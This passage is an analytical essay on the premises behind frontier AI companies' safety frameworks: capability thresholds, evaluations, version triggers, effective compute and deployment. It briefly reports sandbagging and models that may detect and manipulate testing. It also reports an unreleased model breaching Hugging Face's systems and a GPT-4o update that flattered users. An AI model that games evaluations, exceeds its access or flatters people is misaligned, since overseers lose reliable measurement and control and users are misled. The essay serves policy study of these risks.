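# What frontier AI safety frameworks assume about the systems they govern

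## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they work

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out what it will do when its models become able to help cause very serious harm. The company names the abilities it worries about, promises to test for them, and lists the protections it should have ready before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, in May 2024. All three companies wrote their policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since started to make such documents compulsory.

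### Models, copies and systems

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, with instructions for doing arithmetic on them. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment. Training sets the values of the weights. A program runs the model on an enormous body of text, measures how far off its predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later stages use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly or solutions that a program verifies.

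Training a large model can take months, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. A checkpoint that the company names, assesses or releases as a unit is a version, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone with access to the weights can also train them further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a model better at tax law, for example, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It produces a new set of weights, which may behave quite differently from the old one.

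Users usually interact with a system, which consists of the model plus its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. Different systems can share a model, as do the two products announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing biomedical or security research have to apply for Mythos. Scaffolding is the part of a system that lets a model plan, use tools, retry after a failure and keep notes. A scaffolded model running in a loop with a goal and access to a web browser or command line is an agent, a system that takes many actions toward a goal with little human direction.

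Deployment means putting a model to use. In external deployment, the company that made the model gives outsiders access through an app, through a paid connection to its servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, often to write code or run experiments, and this can start well before any release.

### The if-then design

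The core of a framework is a company's promise to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing. To write this promise, the company starts from a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It then identifies a plausible path from the AI model to that harm, called a threat model, and the ability that path depends on. The capability threshold describes the level at which that ability would start to matter. The company also needs tests, usually called evaluations, that indicate whether a model has reached the threshold, and safeguards that are required once it has.

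People can agree on this design even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. A company that expects them next year and one that expects them in twenty years can make the same conditional promise, and neither has to put heavy safeguards on a weak model. But the design depends heavily on the tests, and on some unstated assumptions about what a model is and when it can do harm.

Frontier safety frameworks focus on extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI applies the full framework to an area of ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify, namely biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.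 Because the risk must be measurable, a danger that OpenAI cannot yet test for rigorously stays off the main list. Several worrying abilities are instead on a secondary list of research topics, including "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use.

Some companies' frameworks include only part of this design. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea in 2023, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe protections for deployed models, and eleven describe security for the weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit to tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities. By METR's count, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42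 and Microsoft) have all nine of the elements it looked for. Cohere's policy is a different kind of document, mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI has two thresholds in each of its three areas. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" means that it opens a new kind of route. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the model's assistance is compared with what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The date is fixed because a company that compared each new model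 only with the previous one could miss a meaningful increase made up of many small ones.

The process applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Domain experts developed the biological tests, which cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the idea to the release. These tests measure how useful the model's information would be, including for solving laboratory problems, and whether the system can work directly with outside tools, for instance to order materials online.

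A finished product would refuse many of these questions, which would make it look less capable than it is. So OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolding available. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the aim here is to find what a determined attacker could extract. If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, assessments by outside organizations, or studies in a biology laboratory.

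Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for further investigation. OpenAI also calls for a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so no score is decisive by itself. The company seems to lean toward caution at this step. Its companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were.

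Suppose the group finds that a model is High. OpenAI must then protect the weights against theft, with measures such as encryption, tightly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Before any external release it must also have safeguards against misuse, and it can argue for their adequacy on several grounds:

- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around refusals.
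- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, automated and human review catches the user before the harm grows too large.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model are not the people in the threat model.

OpenAI lists possible evidence for each claim. For monitoring, it suggests measuring how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

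A second document, the Safeguards Report, matches each route to harm with the safeguards meant to block it and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may advise but have no vote. Neither "meaningful" nor "sufficiently" is defined numerically.

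The promise also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge doing so, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic has a very similar threshold, which it applied in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model that September. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It released the general product, Fable, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

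### The frameworks and their current versions

Diplomacy helped the idea spread quickly after 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. The three oldest major frameworks matter most for what follows.

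| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 19, 2023 | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 17, 2024 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |

These frameworks change often. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy, which has gone through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that changed what the "then" in the if-then promise commits Anthropic to.

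Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version (2026) has a table that lists, for each threshold, Anthropic's own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The argument about competition may well be right, but this promise is weaker than the one Anthropic made in 2023. The 2026 version also introduced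 periodic Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework was still in effect in November 2026. On 10 November, the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models. The newest version of Google DeepMind's framework on the company's own list is 3.1.

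OpenAI's current text is the oldest of the three. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs of a model with critical hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December. The 2025 thresholds remain in use, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used them to designate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity.

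### The legal duty to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts a similar duty on large developers and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Together, these rules make the if-then design a legal requirement, or close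 to one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for statutes to go further, with mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their voluntary frameworks and met these duties in separate documents. Anthropic uses a compliance framework for statutory requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet requirements in both California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out.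 California requires developers to comply with the framework they publish under the statute, so a promise that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework probably has less legal force.

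## The assumptions that link a test result to a release decision

A test result is evidence about one set of weights, in one set-up, on one date. A company that bases a release decision on that result has to assume it will hold through months of use by people who will write their own software around the model and may train it further.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to stating this step explicitly. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the company's capability thresholds poses an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning depends on many assumptions, including that the model people use is the one Google tested and that the tests are good enough to find a dangerous ability if the model has one.

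Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument is the rule that connects evidence to a claim. In a frontier framework, the claim is that a release is acceptably safe, and the evidence is mostly test results. The companies leave much of the argument unwritten, so readers have to reconstruct it.

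### How to find an unstated assumption

Google treats two checkpoints as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. This definition makes sense only if that run, the first and largest stage of training, usually matters more than later training.

The events that trigger an assessment also show what a company expects to matter. OpenAI applies its framework to any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. This rule alone would not require a new assessment if a system became more dangerous without a new or updated deployment. The choice of test conditions reflects an assumption too. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolding available at the time, which is a good guide to later misuse only if later scaffolding is not much better.

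The most useful way to find these assumptions is to imagine that a company followed its procedure perfectly and the release still ended in disaster. The company was assuming that whatever caused the disaster would not happen. This method is easy to abuse because a critic can always think of another possible failure, so it should be limited to conditions that the procedure depends on and that could plausibly fail.

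A company can rely on an assumption without believing it. OpenAI evidently does not believe that its tests find everything, since it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Yet it acts as if the tests find enough, because the results of such a round go into the report on which the release decision depends.

This difference affects what counts as a good objection. Evidence against a belief is a reason to give it up. A simplification is always inaccurate, and everyone involved may know it, so an objection has to address how large the error can get and whether the company would notice in time. All three major frameworks contain many hedges, so a critic who quotes only the main rules will often be attacking a position that nobody holds.

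### The argument in five premises

No company has published the argument in this form, but the following premises seem to be what the frameworks need.

1. Version: changes that matter for safety arrive as identifiable versions, and these trigger an assessment.
2. Fixed weights: what the company assessed stays as it was, and stays in the company's hands.
3. Model: ability belongs mainly to the model, so the developer's own test set-ups put a bound on what other people will get from it.
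4. Measurement: tests find a dangerous ability before it matters.
5. Deployment: exposure to harm starts at a release that the developer chooses, and the release is limited, watched and reversible.

The conclusion is that a model which passes its tests, or which has suitable safeguards, is acceptably safe in use.

Suppose a company tests a model's biological abilities in March, finds them well below the threshold, and releases the model in April. If the measurement premise is false, the March result may be wrong, and the testers may have missed that the model could already help a novice make a weapon.

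Even a correct test result is a result about the testers' set-up. If the model premise is false, a customer who later writes better scaffolding may get help that the testers could not get from the same weights. The weights may also change after the assessment if the fixed-weights premise is false, because a customer fine-tunes them, a thief retrains a stolen copy, or the system keeps learning from use.

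The version premise is about the developer's own changes. If it fails, the company may improve the model in many small steps, none big enough to count as a new version, until by September its customers are using a model nobody has assessed. If the deployment premise fails, the April date loses its importance, because the model may have done damage inside the company in February, before the test, or the company may have published the weights and be unable to take them back.

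A company that finds a dangerous ability adds safeguards. It still needs the same assumptions, arguably even more, because the model is now known to have the ability. Google notes that releasing a model's weights, or modifying them without authorization, may let someone remove the safeguards trained into the model. Monitoring works only on copies the company runs or can observe, and restricted access works only while the company decides who has access. Safeguards also have to fit the way a model might cause harm, so an ability the tests missed may have no safeguard.

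Safety certification in older industries rests on similar premises. Lee and colleagues describe how engineers in those industries build a system to a precise specification and check it against fixed requirements, after which the safety justification largely holds until the design changes. They argue that AI doesn't fit this pattern because developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and because the risks shift with fine-tuning, scaffolding and context. A business that builds on another company's model may also not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues are writing about formal safety cases, which are more demanding than most of what the frameworks require, but the problems they list overlap heavily with the five premises.

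### The premises in the companies' own words

In each cell of this table, the first quotation shows the premise and the second qualifies it. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Some of the Anthropic quotations come from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

| Premise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
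| Version | "an analysis of an individual model's relevant risks"; but "Risk Reports will not be published with each new model release" | "any new or updated deployment"; but also "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | "external deployment of subsequent versions of the model"; but also "various checkpoints upon the completion of a post-training run" |
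| Fixed weights | "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights"; but also "the possibility of unauthorized modification of models" | "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures"; but "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | "base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run"; but "capability improvements after the risk assessment" |
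| Model | "relevant model capabilities and behaviors"; but "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" | "with the best presently-available scaffolds"; but "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" | "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess"; but "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone" |
| Measurement | "Capability assessments demonstrating that AI models lack the ability"; but "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing" | "thresholds we can measure"; but "undermining the validity of such evaluations" | "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached"; but "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate" |
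| Deployment | "all publicly deployed models as of the coverage date"; but also "internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research" | "before they are deployed"; but "safeguards even during the development of the covered system" | "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development"; but "external deployment and high-risk internal deployment" |

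The companies share these premises partly because they borrow from one another. OpenAI says its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards have a parallel in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

Google has the most detailed procedure for handling new versions. It carries out a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment. A later version needs another if it has meaningful new abilities or material gains in performance, and Google believes these changes could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Staff look for such changes by checking various checkpoints after each round of post-training, the training that follows the main run. They consider a checkpoint's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may add a light version of the dangerous-capability tests. Google therefore relies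 on more than version names, but it assumes that changes come from training runs that end.

OpenAI's framework has a looser rule for incremental updates, which it covers if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This is somewhat circular, since a company has to test an update to learn whether the gain is large. General benchmarks or reports from early users might hint at a large gain, but the rule works best for gains that are easy to see.

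Anthropic has moved furthest from assessing one version at a time. Its Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover all of its public models as of a given date, along with some internal ones. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. An earlier edition of its policy used a numerical trigger, either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute multiplies growth in computing power by growth in algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. That rule could catch gradual change even if the company never named a new version. All three companies seem to use the version as a unit more for convenience than because of a belief about how AI develops.

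The fixed-weights premise is closer to a real belief, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI expects that a model fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly. This is a prediction about how far such changes usually go, and it could be wrong. Anthropic's recommendations for weapons risks cover outsiders who reach a model through its products or by theft. At higher thresholds they also cover people who modify the weights. Google allows for publishing weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, after which it no longer controls them. Google's staff may also consider capability improvements after an assessment. Those could include improvements in a system that learns from its own use, but Google does not mention that case.

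Google is unusually open about the model premise. It accepts that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into testing, so it wants its evaluations to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does, so it may judge a model partly by how much the model has sped up Google's own work. Google also expects the speed-up to come from several models built into a workflow. That is a reason to assess the workflow, but Google uses it mainly to justify less costly protection of the weights, since a stolen model would be less useful on its own.

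Anthropic departs from the premise in a different way. Its table of thresholds covers "capability or usage", and a system can meet the threshold for high-stakes misalignment partly because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. The same weights could therefore meet the threshold in some uses but not others. The older practice also continues of assessing the model and treating products as extensions of it. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) documented dots, its new always-on agents, in an appendix to the existing safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers them.

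The measurement premise also underlies OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable to get thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its secondary list in 2025. Its reasons included the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and the fact that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But difficulty in testing for a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

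The companies also disagree about how much room for error to leave. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety buffer between the test result that raises the alarm and the threshold itself. It dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to catch models that might cross the main ones before the next assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates. If it judges that the model is still far from the main threshold, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert threshold was badly placed, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google was correcting a mistake or relaxing its standard.

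The tests sometimes work as intended. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that, after internal evaluations of Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. The company had this warning weeks before the model's public release.

The assumption about deployment is changing fastest. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only before external release, and it considers ordinary controls such as background checks sufficient against misuse by insiders. Its rules for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability, and it requires protection for a Critical model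 during development. Anthropic promises to analyze an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, by which time staff may have been using it for a while.

Events in 2026 pushed OpenAI further from the assumption that harm begins at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal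 deployment and external deployment.

### How outside readers have judged the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they include whether a company states its essential assumptions. The paper gives each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

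The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic had the highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
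| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last row is the most relevant to the five premises because it covers how a company decides what risk is acceptable and connects that decision to measurements and safeguards. A company could copy every rival's best practice and still miss most of the available points. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, which is a serious gap if the argument depends on tests finding a danger in time.

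Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. They accept that scoring involves judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company may also do more, or less, than it writes down. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are probably out of date.

The vagueness can have legal consequences, though. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. A violation would be particularly hard to establish if it involved an assumption the company never wrote down.

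*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses affordance analysis, which examines how strongly something pushes its users toward an action. It found that OpenAI's framework "requests" evaluation of a few risks, "demands" evaluation of none, and "encourages" deployment of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. It also compared OpenAI's three main areas with 24 risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository and counted 21 that the framework gives lower priority.

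That count is a weak criticism, since OpenAI wrote the framework for a few extreme harms and handles many other risks elsewhere. The finding about "Medium" also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI dropped that label from the 2025 text. The label presumably refers to a model that has some dangerous ability but has not reached High, and OpenAI's rules let such a model go ahead without the safeguards that High requires.

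The finding that the framework requires nothing reflects the discretion it gives OpenAI. OpenAI writes that every covered model undergoes automated tests before deployment, but its Safety Advisory Group decides which ambiguous cases are covered, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. So even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would also depend on managers choosing to follow the procedure.

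OpenAI's choice of which risks to include has also been disputed. The first version of its framework had a threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, reasoning that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need a society-wide response. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects need such a response but did not accept this as a reason to drop the category.

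### The case for a simple unit

The companies can answer much of this criticism well, because a model version is a practical thing to test. Engineers can keep a copy of its weights, repeat a test on it, and say exactly which model a safety report describes. A company that tried to assess every combination of weights, tools and customers would never finish.

Frequent assessment also has a drawback. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated post-training improvements, and found that the schedule led teams to run tests often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. It extended the interval to six months. It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it considered them too rigid, and now asks what a developer would have to argue to show that its models are safe. OpenAI relies on automated tests partly because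 they can keep up with frequent releases.

The companies also present the frameworks as provisional. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", and Google expects its own to change substantially. On this view, the five premises are working simplifications that a company can replace when they stop being accurate. This is a fair approach in a young field, provided that the company replaces a premise before relying on it causes harm.

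In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It seems not to have published an update before it designated Astra as Critical. It did change its practice in time, or nearly so: it paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and tightened the monitoring and isolation of its research systems. These changes probably matter more to OpenAI's engineers than the published framework does, but outsiders who want to hold the company to its commitments have to rely mainly on the published text.

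## Whether AI systems come in separate versions

AI companies change their models more or less continuously and must decide which changes justify new tests for dangerous abilities. The version premise is that the changes that matter for safety arrive as identifiable versions, so a company that assesses each important version will not miss much.

A company partly decides what counts as a version, because it chooses which checkpoint to name and release. It can train the same model further and release a later checkpoint under the same name or a new one. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was holding back some large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", and it restarted the largest on August 28. "Astra" therefore refers more to a line of related models than to one set of weights.

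### What each company counts as new

Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has material gains in ability and those gains could undermine the earlier case for its safety. Google measures the gains "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment", so small improvements add up until the next full assessment. Even a large gain does not require a new assessment if Google believes its earlier reasoning still stands.

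Google's glossary gives a less careful example of a material increase, in which a model reaches a critical level "that the previous version of the model had not reached". If the previous version had reached that level without anyone noticing, the next version would not count under this wording.

OpenAI compares each deployment with its capability thresholds and existing safeguards, not with an earlier model. Because the thresholds stay fixed as models improve, a long series of small updates cannot raise the baseline for comparison. Deployments also fit real products better than numbered models do, since the rule can apply even when the weights have not changed, for instance when OpenAI adds a significant new feature that makes its existing reports no longer reasonably applicable.

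The weak part is the wording on incremental updates. It covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" but does not give the baseline, which might be the previous version, the last version OpenAI tested fully, or OpenAI's own forecast. The word "unexpectedly" suggests the forecast. If so, a series of updates that each brought the expected gain would never qualify under this wording, however large the total gain. The general rule would still apply, but only if somebody suspected that a threshold was within reach.

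OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, are also far apart. Once a model has reached High in some area and has a Safeguards Report, a somewhat stronger successor may be able to rely on the same report until it approaches Critical. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group considers a model's capability when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, but for a minor update, someone first has to decide that the framework applies.

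Anthropic once had the most concrete rule for when a model needed comprehensive testing. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the company gave new and existing models a preliminary assessment to see whether they were "notably more capable" than the last model it had comprehensively assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic then aimed to finish the comprehensive tests and decide on the result within about a month. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order it.

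Some of the thresholds also depend on the idea of distinct versions. An AI system meets one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement if it causes a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024. Anthropic compares the current pace of AI progress with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations. These definitions get harder to apply if a company replaces its big launches with frequent small updates, because people can disagree about where one generation ends.

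### What effective compute measures

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as an equivalent amount of computation. A developer first measures how performance on a set of tasks rises as it trains a baseline model with more computation. It then tests a new model on the same tasks and works out how much computation the baseline method would have needed to match it. If that is four times what the baseline model used, effective compute has risen fourfold.

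The measure therefore counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as in computing power. In an example from Anthropic, each triples in a year, so the measure rises ninefold. At that rate, it would rise 81-fold in two years.

The definition in Anthropic's 2025 policy applies to pretrained models, which have been through the first and largest stage of training but not the later ones. The company planned to track the measure on a weighted mix of relevant data, such as coding and science, and called this an open research question. It had no comparable measure for improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts or scaffolding, so it used calendar time for those.

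This became a serious limitation as companies got more of their progress from training after pretraining. By April 2025, OpenAI could release better models more often because advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training". A measure tied to pretraining would capture little of that progress. The calendar rule would at least require a new assessment after six months, but how much models improve in that time can vary enormously.

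OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied evaluations to effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies' current frameworks use words such as "material" and "significantly" instead of such numbers.

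The numbers were probably more precise than anyone could measure, but they allowed an employee or auditor to say that an assessment was overdue. Showing that a company has broken a rule about "significant" gains is much harder when the company decides what is significant.

### How small updates add up

Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then releases a series of updates, each raising effective compute by 20 percent. Its policy requires a new assessment after a fourfold rise.

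If the company compares each update with the previous version, it always finds a rise of 20 percent, and the new assessment never comes due. If it compares each update with the last version it assessed, the rise after *n* updates is a factor of 1.2 to the power *n*. That factor is 3.6 after seven updates and 4.3 after eight, so the assessment comes due at the eighth. The table also shows when the same series would reach the numbers in the first OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

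| Updates since the last assessment | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the last assessed version | Early trigger reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | None |
| 4 | 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold | OpenAI's (twofold) |
| 8 | 1.2-fold | 4.3-fold | Anthropic's (fourfold) |
| 10 | 1.2-fold | 6.2-fold | Google DeepMind's (sixfold) |
| 20 | 1.2-fold | 38-fold | All three |

None of the companies has adopted the bad version of this rule. Google compares a new version with the last checkpoint it fully assessed, and Anthropic's 2025 policy did much the same. OpenAI compares models with fixed thresholds, though its wording on incremental updates is unclear.

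Anthropic's current policy could still let small updates add up to a large change without triggering a separate risk analysis. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. A system card can count as public analysis. If each of eight small updates came with a short system card, the baseline would rise each time, and no single update would look significantly more capable. Anthropic would have examined every update, but how well would depend on how thorough the system cards were.

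Measurement error complicates this further. On a hypothetical test where a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, a 20 percent increase adds only 0.8 points and a fourfold increase adds 6. If the test has 500 questions and the model gets about 70 percent of them right, chance alone typically shifts its score by about 2 points, and the difference between two such scores by nearly 3.

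A company that compared each version with the one before it on this test would order a new assessment only by accident, with a chance of about 4 percent at each update. A company that compared each version with the last one assessed would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing at the eighth update that an assessment was due. To detect a single 20 percent update reliably, the test would need more than 25,000 questions. Giving both models the same questions and running the test several times both help.

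An error in the baseline is especially harmful because it affects every later comparison. If the assessed model scored 2 points too high by chance, the fourfold rise would not show up until about the eleventh update, by which time the real rise would be more than sevenfold. The obvious remedy is to leave a margin, for instance by reassessing when the measured rise reaches threefold.

A fourfold rule lets a model improve by up to about fourfold without a full assessment, which is safe only if the last assessed model was further than that from being dangerous. Anthropic's original policy therefore paired the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer. After dropping the buffer, Anthropic relied on informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. It also noted that if a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training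 to less than a fourfold increase. This is a sensible change, but it replaces a fixed rule with one person's judgment.

### Three cases from OpenAI

All of these rules serve mainly to detect gains in ability, but an update can cause other kinds of problems. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

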